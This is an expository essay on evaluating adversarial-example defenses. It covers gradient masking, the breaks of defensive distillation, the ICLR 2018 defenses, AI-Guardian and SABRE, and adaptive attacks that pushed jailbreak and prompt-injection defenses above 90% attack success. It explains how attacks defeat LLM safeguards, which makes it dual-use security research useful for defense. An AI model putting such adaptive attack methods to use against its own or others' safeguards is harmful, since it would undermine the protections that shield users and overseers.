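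Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own bounded attack. He used a stronger version of the model, with all 54 layers of the network. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models because nobody had released them, so the two results concern different systems. Chance could also explain much of the gap, because Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 images, and 14 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 22%.

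Fort was right that the first attack was invalid, but a valid attack has since shown that the 48% was an overestimate for the released system. A flawed refutation neither strengthens nor weakens a claim, and a later attack can still refute it.

In their corrected work, Zhang and colleagues used one program to save the altered images to disk and a separate program to test them against the original defense and data. Anyone can measure the saved images to check whether an attack stayed in scope, without having to trust the attack code.

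Fort raised another difficulty, this time with attacks that respect the limit. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images that his bounded attack had altered, along with a short list of possible classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the model did. The ε limit is supposed to keep the content of the picture the same. If the picture now looks like a road, it is odd to call "road" an error, yet the benchmark counts it as a successful attack.

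Two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, though. Zhang and colleagues inspected their own altered images and recognized some of the changes, but not others, as features of the new class. Changed content may therefore explain some of the successful attacks, but nobody has shown that it explains a fall from 48% to 14%. To find out, researchers could ask people to label a random sample of the successfully attacked images without giving them a short list of answers.

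### A test weaker than its label

The first attack on the self-ensemble used more power than the threat model allowed, whereas the attacks in DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, used less. Ling and colleagues, who presented DeepSec at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, made adversarial examples for an undefended model, replayed them against defended models, and described the setting as "non-adaptive and white-box".

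Carlini (2019) objects in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that a white-box attacker must at least have direct access to the defended model. DeepSec's attacker could not even query it, so the results show only whether attacks transfer from one model to another, which is a much weaker test. He had raised the point earlier on the project's GitHub page, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), with the example of a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on that computer, but only because it was written for other machines.

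DeepSec also treated some defenses unfairly. One of them, a form of adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), was meant for ℓ∞ changes below 0.031 on CIFAR-10. DeepSec also tested it on that dataset under other distance measures and with ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Carlini accepts that researchers may test outside a stated threat model if they say so explicitly. DeepSec's version of the defense also used a smaller network than the original, trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and mixed in unaltered images. A poor score for that model is weak evidence about the original defense, because the system S has changed.

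DeepSec then averaged its results across threat models. According to Carlini, a reported robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels) 5% of the time, then pick one of the available attacks at random. No real attacker would behave like this. One of DeepSec's own results should have been a warning, because attackers on MNIST did worse with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.6 than with a limit of 0.2. Every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6, so the attacks at 0.6 must have missed some changes that would have worked.

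The platform's maintainer replied on GitHub that the paper had stated its scope at the start of Section II, which assumes an attacker who knows the target model fully but is unaware of any defense. He added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. His second point is true, but it applies to every measured result, which is why such results are only upper bounds on robustness. It is a reason for researchers to report how hard they tried to break a defense, but it doesn't justify leaving out adaptive attacks.

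The definition in Section II doesn't justify the white-box label either. Once a model has a defense, the defended model is the target, so an attacker who doesn't know about the defense doesn't fully know the target. Carlini answered that the paper should state the limit in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and next to every general finding. For example, where the paper concluded that most defenses could withstand some attacks, he wanted it to specify "transfer-only attacks". By then, a speaker at another security conference had quoted the paper as evidence that existing defenses work in the white-box setting.

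### Can authors hide behind a narrow threat model?

The in-scope rule seems to reward defenders for writing threat models that are too narrow. A defender could try many attacks and write a threat model that includes only the ones that failed. Critics could then show that the system is useless, but under the rule they could not say they had broken it.

A defense for MNIST by Madry and colleagues shows that a true claim can fall far short of useful protection. It was designed for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and by mid-2018 nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) let an attacker repaint the background as long as the digit stayed legible, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a single line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge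 of the model, and half the time it produced an error within six queries. Neither attack refuted the claim, because both went outside the ℓ∞ limit, but anyone who planned to rely on the model would want to know about them.

The argument for the rule is that no defense survives an attacker without limits, so a refutation that ignores the limit is uninformative. The limit also has to be precise. Herley gives the example of a claim that holds "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", but nobody can convincingly show that this condition has been met. Both sides of the self-ensemble dispute ended up agreeing about the bug because they accepted the same limit, 8/255. A vaguer limit would have prevented Fort from showing that the first attack was invalid and Zhang and colleagues from showing that the second was valid.

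Carlini and colleagues see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had once used such an attacker, but only to show that some defenses failed even against it. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and they discourage others from citing their work to support this threat model.

The rule therefore prevents false claims that a defense has been broken, but critics can still question the authors' choice of attacker. Authors can use the rule to evade fair criticism only if they motivate a defense with one attacker and test it against another. A reader can check for this by comparing the danger described in the introduction with the set A in the experiments.

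### Toy games and real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε. Many of the papers gave security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable. They concluded that most of this work studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern.

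The most common motivating example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car also has to cope with signs that the wind has blown down. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers will tolerate it. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image makes it from scratch, so there is no original image to measure a distance from.

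An even simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for a mistake. Many defenses raise a model's error rate on these inputs, which makes the model more vulnerable to this attack than it would be with no defense.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, disagreed with this part and put his view in a separate subsection. For security, he argued, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A designer should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often attackers are likely to appear. If they account for a share p of the inputs, a defense is worthwhile when

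p × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost without attack).

In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model performed better overall than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified type were present at least 7.1% of the time. This implies that the defense's gain under attack was about 13 times its loss without one. A deployer can compare that threshold with how often they expect attacks, but only attackers who obey the ε limit count, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find any.

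Defenders of the small-perturbation work usually reply that robustness to small changes is necessary for real security, though not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the older image research this way in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The argument is sound when the real attacker can make any small change. Someone who can crop a video can also change its pixels slightly, so a filter that fails against slight pixel changes fails against that person too. The argument is weaker for an attacker who puts a sticker on a street sign. That attacker cannot set individual pixels in the car's camera, so the car could be safe from everything they can do and still fail the ε test.

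Herley's argument shows why experience is unlikely to settle whether ε-robustness is necessary for security. One successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient, but refuting the claim that it is necessary would require showing that a system without it is secure, which no observation can do. For the same reason, no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure. Anyone who says that ε-robustness is necessary therefore relies on an assumption about what attackers can do, and has to defend that assumption directly.

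Herley warns that this means security advice only grows, since a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the people who introduced the ε limit on small perturbations intended it as an easily measured toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions worked by training directly for the chosen measure, and they did not seem to carry over to other threat models. That counts against the hope that the toy problem would lead to general protection, but it has no bearing on the claim of necessity.

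### Where language models blur the line

Researchers on image classifiers had to limit how much an attacker could change an image, because the right answer depends on the picture. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no original prompt for the attacker to stay close to, because a developer wants the model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the prompt. Jailbreak researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model.

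The in-scope rule is in one respect easier to apply when A contains every possible prompt, because no prompt is out of scope and a single successful prompt refutes a claim that none exists. But authors mostly report an attack success rate, and that rate depends on which prompts the testers chose from an unlimited set. A critic who gets a higher rate with different prompts may have found a weakness or may only have picked a harder sample.

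Some successful attacks also seem too trivial to count. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage the user just typed, the model produces harmful text but the user learns nothing. Rando and colleagues find no agreed standard for ruling out such cases.

The property P is just as unsettled, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early researchers judged a model's answers by searching for fixed phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. People without expertise may also be unable to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. A defense that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful outputs as the filter. The author and the critic can therefore agree on what the model wrote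 but disagree about whether the defense failed.

Even S can change, because companies update their models without announcing it. A critic may therefore be attacking a different version from the one the author tested. A successful attack shows that the current system is vulnerable, but the earlier claim may have been true when the author made it.

Prompt injection is a partial exception. The attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making an assistant send an email the user did not ask for, and a tester can check whether the email went out. This makes P clear, but the attacker's options are still unlimited, which leaves A unclear.

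Rando and colleagues consider the objection that this shift is a sign of maturity, since researchers have moved from toy problems to real attackers. Researchers could still restore a limit, for example by allowing only an added passage of fixed length or a bounded change to a sentence. Rando and colleagues accept that an attack on a loosely defined target can be valuable when the possible harm is clear and immediate. For scientific progress they recommend narrow, formal problems, and they want authors to specify which of the two purposes a paper serves. Language-model research has the real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues had found missing from work with precise rules, but its own rules are often too imprecise for a critic to show that a defense has failed on its own terms.

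## Defenses that failed under their own threat models

Since 2016, researchers have re-tested dozens of image-classifier defenses under the attack limits set in the original papers, and many of the reported figures fell sharply. Often the original tests had searched for attacks using a method that the defense disabled without making the model more robust.

### Gradient masking

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, brings the image back within ε of the original if it has moved farther than that, and repeats this many times.

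This gradient search fails if the gradient is zero, random or wrong, even when adversarial examples exist within ε. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to the classifier. Raising a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. Raising it to 0.51 changes the rounded pixel from 0 to 1 and may change the label. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defense leaves adversarial examples in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. A tester who relies on the gradient will record a failed attack and may report the model as robust.

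### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training one network normally and then training a second on the first one's probabilities. For an input labeled 7, the second network might learn from 80% for 7 and 20% for 1 instead of the plain label. The paper assumed an attacker who had access to the trained network, wanted a particular wrong label, and could change at most 112 input values, because people or detection software might notice more changes.

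They tested the defense with one existing attack on 100 images from each dataset, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels in turn. At the best setting, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped a second existing attack.

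That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified the first attack and got the wrong label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) then presented three new attacks, one for each common distance measure. All three succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

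The new attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could change an image, so a 100% success rate is weak evidence by itself, but the changes were small. When Carlini and Wagner chose a wrong label at random as the target, they had to change an average of 19 pixels on MNIST to fool the defended network, compared with 16 for an undefended one. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15 and 13.

The original attack had failed because of how the network calculated probabilities. A classifier produces a score for each label, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. During training, Papernot and colleagues divided the scores by a constant T, the temperature, before raising e to them, and set T back to 1 afterwards. With T = 100, the network learned to compensate by producing scores roughly 100 times larger.

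If the top two scores normally differ by 5, the runner-up's probability is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the winner's. If they differ by 500, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Dividing the scores by T again while calculating the gradient was enough to make it usable.

Distillation shrank the network's gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which made Papernot and colleagues' attack fail but did not make the network robust, as they had thought. They had also found that higher temperatures gave more protection, but Carlini and Wagner found almost no relation between temperature and how much they had to alter an image to fool the network. The second existing attack still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The 0.45% success rate was therefore accurate for one attack but did not hold for every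 attacker who could change 112 values.

### Nine papers at one conference

The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted thirteen papers on defenses in 2018. According to Athalye and colleagues, nine of them claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. They re-tested all nine under each paper's own threat model and broke six completely and one partly. The two defenses whose claims held up both used adversarial training.

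The table shows four of the broken defenses and one of the unbroken ones. The ℓ2 limit is a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length.

| Defense | Dataset | Limit | Accuracy reported | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 33% | 0% |
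| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

All seven broken defenses masked gradients. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, which blocks the gradient much as rounding does. Random resizing makes the gradient for one random draw a poor guide to the next. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization," which proposed that defense, dismissed an attack that takes many draws into account as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried it out. PixelDefend passes an image through such a long chain of calculations that its paper described an attack on the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with a simple approximation of the gradient.

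Some of the papers contained evidence that their defenses were weaker than claimed. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attacker, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different model. A white-box attacker can use those same examples, so true white-box accuracy could not be above 67%. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding at the same perturbation limit.

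The seven include some milder cases. The attack on Defense-GAN, the partly broken defense, succeeded only 45% of the time. Another paper proposed a way to detect adversarial examples. Its authors told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade. Accuracy fell to 5% even against an attacker who did not know about the method.

### Thirteen more in 2020

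Two years later, defense authors had become much more likely to try adaptive attacks on their own work. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, that all claimed white-box robustness under a distance limit. Carlini wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that all but three of the papers had included an adaptive attack.

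Tramèr and colleagues kept to each paper's threat model and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they tested. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Gradient masking was again a common cause of failure, and sometimes it was deliberate. One defense kept only the largest values in each network layer and set the rest to zero, so that small changes in the input caused abrupt jumps in the output. Other authors had argued at length that their results did not depend on masking, but Carlini concluded that all of them were wrong.

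The attacks in the original papers had other weaknesses too. Researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own. In some tests, the attack maximized a quantity that poorly predicted whether the model would make a mistake, so even a perfect search could have missed adversarial examples. Readers therefore learn little about how thoroughly a defense was tested from a claim that researchers tried an adaptive attack, unless the paper also explains what they tried and why it should have worked.

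Tramèr and colleagues did not rule out that some version of the underlying ideas might improve robustness, but showing this would require a stronger test.

### AI-Guardian and SABRE

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted one broken defense in 2023 and another in 2024. The first, AI-Guardian, covers part of each image with a secret pattern and shuffles the labels in a secret order. Its threat model assumes that attackers know the underlying network and can query the defended system, but do not know the pattern or the order. The paper argues that attackers would have to hack the server to get them.

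Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered AI-Guardian's secrets without breaking into anything. Changing a pixel covered by its secret pattern has no effect on the output, so 785 queries are enough to find every covered pixel in MNIST. GPT-4 wrote the attack code under his direction. On AI-Guardian's original models, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25, the attack produced the wrong label he chose for 92% of images and reduced accuracy to 0%. AI-Guardian's developers had claimed 98% robustness, and they acknowledged the break. The defense failed mainly because its secrets were easy to recover, a problem Carlini and colleagues had warned about in their 2019 guidance.

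SABRE, a 2024 defense, filters each image before classifying it. Its paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defense. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes four successive breaks of SABRE.

The filter had a usable gradient, but the paper's test code replaced it with a crude approximation. When Carlini removed the approximation and reran the test, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%. With more attack steps it fell to 0%, as did accuracy on CIFAR-10.

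The SABRE team accepted this result and added a step that rounded the pixels. They said it had always been part of the defense but was too unimportant to describe in the paper. Their code for this step's gradient contained an error that made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples. After Carlini corrected it, attacks on MNIST succeeded 21% of the time. An earlier paper had reported a 13% attack success rate against rounding alone, so the rest of SABRE seemed to make the model less robust. On CIFAR-10 the attack always succeeded, though Carlini had to train that model himself because the team had not provided one.

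A third version of the defense, released in late May 2024, changed about 300 lines of code and included a trained CIFAR-10 model. It rounded values at a different point, which made the gradient exactly zero and made the model appear 90% robust. Carlini left out the rounding while searching for adversarial examples, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% accuracy.

The fourth version, released on June 4, had no rounding. The authors said this code had produced the original results, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part of the defense. Carlini could not reproduce those results with the new code. The standard attack raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. When he moved the pixels in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 4%. According to Carlini, the authors would not check the altered images he sent them. Each revision changed the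 system S, and the authors' accounts conflict, so readers cannot tell which system the published figures describe.

SABRE's authors also disputed the scope of their claim. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and said they had left attacks designed for SABRE to future work. They considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini replied that the paper never gave this definition, and that a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient. Even under the authors' narrow definition, the first break refutes the claim, because Carlini had only removed a fault from their own test.

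### Checking a result against the gray image

A reader could have rejected some of SABRE's results without running any code. SABRE reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, but an attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same gray square, so no model can exceed about 10%.

They accepted the theory but replied that no particular attack was guaranteed to find such an alteration. That might be a fair reply about attacks that have to search for one, but this attack needs no search because it uses the same gray square for every image.

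An ℓ2 distance of 0.5 × 28 = 14 is also enough to turn any MNIST image into the gray square. At an ℓ∞ limit of 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other. Yet Carlini points out that the AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded no more than 30% of the time at a limit of 2.0.

Most defense claims involve much smaller limits, at which the gray image is not a permitted attack. The check is still useful for these claims if the paper also reports results at larger limits. An impossible figure at 0.5 means the attack failed where success was easy, so readers have little reason to trust the same attack at 0.3.

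SABRE's results contained another warning sign. On a collection of spoken commands, the model was about 84% accurate without an attack and up to 96% accurate under attack. The paper's explanation is that the filter works harder on noisier inputs and also removes noise that was there before the attack. But as Carlini observes, an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, and here that would have caused more errors than the attacks in the paper.

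### What a good detector would imply

Some defenses, called detectors, can also reject an input as suspicious. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how to check claims about them. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within ε.

Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects anything but is robust only up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The new classifier works as follows:

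1. It runs the detector on x′ and returns the detector's label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects x′, it searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.

The search always finds an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly. The new classifier is therefore right whenever the detector is robust. The search would take far too long in practice, but the classifier exists in principle and needs no extra training data.

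A reader can now compare a detector's claimed robustness with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. For example, the figures reported for one CIFAR-10 detector imply 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. That in turn implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier at the time reached only 30% at that distance.

Many papers report error rates instead of robust accuracy, but readers can calculate a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting those rates from 100%. Another CIFAR-10 detector mislabeled 5% of ordinary images, missed up to 19% of attacks, and wrongly rejected up to 20% of ordinary images at a distance of 4. Its robust accuracy would be at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%, although the best known classifier at a distance of 2 reached only 10%.

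Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. Those 12 claims could still be true, because a very slow classifier could in theory be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, since robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. Certified results fit the theorem well. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 reached 39% at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

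A claim can pass this check and still be false. Three of the 14 detectors were also among the 13 defenses broken in 2020. The check would have flagged two of them, but the third would have passed because its claimed 66% was below the 79% that the best classifier reached at half the distance.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from several AI companies and universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a similar re-test of twelve language-model defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90% for most of the twelve.

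Attacks on two defenses that add instructions or markers to the prompt had success rates as low as 1% in a static test, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The rates were 2% and 96% for MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks. PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections, did better than the other filters, but 71% of attacks got past it.

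Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the contestants together succeeded on every task, while an automated attack succeeded on 69%. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring software.

It is harder to show that these defenses failed under their own threat models than it was for the image defenses, because the papers set no common limit like ε. Some of the attacks also used information that an outsider might not have, such as a filter's confidence score. Against one defense, MELON, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it, so secrecy would have helped only a little.

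Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defenses, so their attack success rates can't be used to rank the defenses. A defense with a high rate can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues see some practical value in filters, for example, because they can stop unsophisticated attacks.

### What held up

Adversarial training is the main success among defenses without a certificate. The version by Madry and colleagues chooses the network's weights θ to minimize the average, over the training images x with labels y, of

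max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ).

At each training step, the computer searches for the permitted alteration δ that causes the largest error, and the network learns from the result. Because the search is repeated as the network changes, the network cannot do well by learning to resist only a fixed set of attacks. Several of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had used attacks prepared in advance.

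Adversarial training kept its 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. By 2022, the best adversarially trained classifier had reached about 79% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and Tramèr called adversarial training the only empirical defense to have "stood the test of time". Adversarially trained models still make many mistakes under attack, and they are less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained ones.

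The strength of the search for attacks during training also matters. The SABRE paper reported that attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model succeeded more than 70% of the time at ε = 0.3, while Carlini gives the correct figure as 11%. The SABRE team explained that they had trained the model with seven search steps instead of the usual 40. This weak baseline would have exaggerated SABRE's advance even if SABRE's own figures had been right.

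Certificates also held up within their stated bounds, as they must if the proof and code are correct. But certified accuracy at a limit of 4/255 was 39%, about half the 79% that adversarial training reached in tests at the same limit.

A simple output filter did well on a narrower task. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave a chatbot three secrets in its standing instructions and let an adaptive attacker try to extract them. The filter was ordinary software outside the model that blocked any reply containing text from those instructions. It let nothing through in 15,000 attempts. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself gave way within 300 rounds of ten attempts each. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attempts, which would make 30,000, but gives the total as 15,000.)

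The zero may overstate the filter's success because the scoring software also searched for exact matches. If the model had revealed a secret in encoded or reworded form, both the filter and the scorer could have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not test conversations in which an attacker builds up to a request over several messages, and their company sells this kind of testing. The result supports using such a filter to stop exact copies of a known secret, but it does not apply to harmful text in general, because nobody can list every forbidden string in advance.

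### How often defenses fail

None of these defenses was chosen at random. Carlini chose AI-Guardian because a top conference had accepted it and he thought it was obviously insecure. Tramèr and colleagues looked for defenses that illustrated different ideas, and took only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, so they did not hide any that survived. Nasr and colleagues wanted to cover a wide range of techniques. Researchers who fail to break a defense may also never publish the attempt.

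The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to a base rate for failure because it covered every accepted paper of a defined type. Seven of the nine defenses (78%) failed at least partly. If the nine were a random sample of similar papers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 97%. The two that held up both used adversarial training as their main method.

The 2020 results suggest that defenses still failed at a high rate even after most authors had begun to try adaptive attacks. A skilled attacker therefore probably has a better than even chance of substantially lowering the reported accuracy of a new image defense that claims white-box robustness, has no certificate, and does not rely mainly on adversarial training. The evidence does not support a more precise figure.

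The twelve failures of language model defenses show that a near-zero attack success rate on a static test is weak evidence of robustness. They do not show what share of all such defenses would fail, or that attacks on a new defense would succeed 90% of the time. There is also no such failure rate for black-box claims, or for most of the hundreds of image defenses that Carlini estimates researchers publish every year.

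## How conditions drop out in abstracts, citations and news

Few people who rely on a defense have read its results table. They know the result from an abstract, a sentence in another paper, a company's announcement or a headline, all of which have to leave something out. These shorter versions often keep the percentage but omit which attackers, system or data it describes.

### From the results table to the abstract

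Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their abstract gives only the MNIST result, a fall in the attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% "on a studied DNN" (deep neural network). It leaves out the CIFAR-10 result, where the remaining success rate was eleven times higher. It also leaves out the limit of 112 changed values and that both results came from a single attack. The paper's title, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, includes no conditions.

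An abstract has room for only a few conditions. The most important one was missing from this abstract, since a slightly modified attack refuted its claim the following year.

Psychologists have measured a similar loss of conditions in their own field. In *Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (2019), DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues searched 1,149 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 for generics, which are statements about a whole kind that don't indicate how many of its members they cover. In an interview with UC Santa Cruz (2019), Callanan contrasted "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". According to the paper's summary, reprinted in *Recently in the sister blog* (2020), 89% of the articles described results with generics and 73% did not mention the participants' race. The team also showed findings to 1,578 online workers and undergraduates, who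 judged them more important when the wording was generic.

DeJesus explains in TheScienceBreaker that small changes can turn a finding into a generic claim, such as switching from the past tense to the present or leaving out a phrase like "under certain circumstances". A defense author does the same by writing "our method resists jailbreaks" instead of "our method resisted 95% of the jailbreaks we tried".

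The 89% figure describes psychology articles and doesn't show how often defense papers use generics. Generics work the same way in both fields, but they probably do more damage in security. People accept exceptions to a generic, so "dogs have four legs" remains true even though some dogs have three. Nobody seeks out the five-year-olds who don't fit a psychology finding in order to cause harm, but an attacker searches for exactly the inputs on which a defense fails.

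*Generics in science communication*, a study of laypeople and scientists, found that participants thought generics applied more widely than past-tense claims but were less credible. If this also holds for defense papers, writing "resisted" instead of "resists" would make a result seem somewhat narrower but more credible, even though authors may fear that careful wording makes it less convincing.

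### What happens in citations

Authors usually summarize a defense they cite in one sentence, and even critics of the defense can leave out the conditions behind its results. In the abstract of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner wrote that defensive distillation can take "an arbitrary neural network" and reduce the success rate of current attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method can be applied to any such network, but the numbers came from one network trained on MNIST, a condition they left out. Their next sentence denied that distillation made networks much more robust, so anyone who read on would not have been misled about the defense.

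Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the spread of a belief that β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis and injures them. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the belief, with 675 citations between them. Of the ten early papers with relevant data, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group. Other papers repeated the belief without adding data, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact.

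Greenberg chose a single belief, so the 94% is not a typical rate even in medicine. The first of these distortions may be weaker for prominent defenses, because their refutations are easy to find. A search for defensive distillation turns up *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Authors can more easily overlook a break of a minor defense. Citations in any field could turn a hypothesis into a fact. The jailbreak defense *AISA*, for example, defines its goal as a safe outcome for any harmful prompt, and a careless citation could present that goal as a finding.

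There are few direct examples from machine learning. In one, a conference speaker presented DeepSec's transfer-only results as white-box evidence. In another, authors cited Carlini and Wagner in support of testing against an attacker unaware of the defense. These cases show that conditions get lost in citations, but not how often. Someone could measure that for defensive distillation by collecting the papers that cited it after July 2016 and counting how many mention the refutation.

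Surveys can spread or correct such errors, since newcomers read them instead of the original papers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) says in its abstract that many defenses have already failed against adaptive attackers. Yet it defines a threat model as the conditions under which a defense is meant to provide security guarantees, and "guarantees" is a strong word for defenses supported mostly by tests. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) warns, as many papers do not, that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker who may have little in common with real ones. It also notes that other researchers have found some of the field's security claims exaggerated.

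### Press releases and machine summaries

Journalists often work from a press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
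|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

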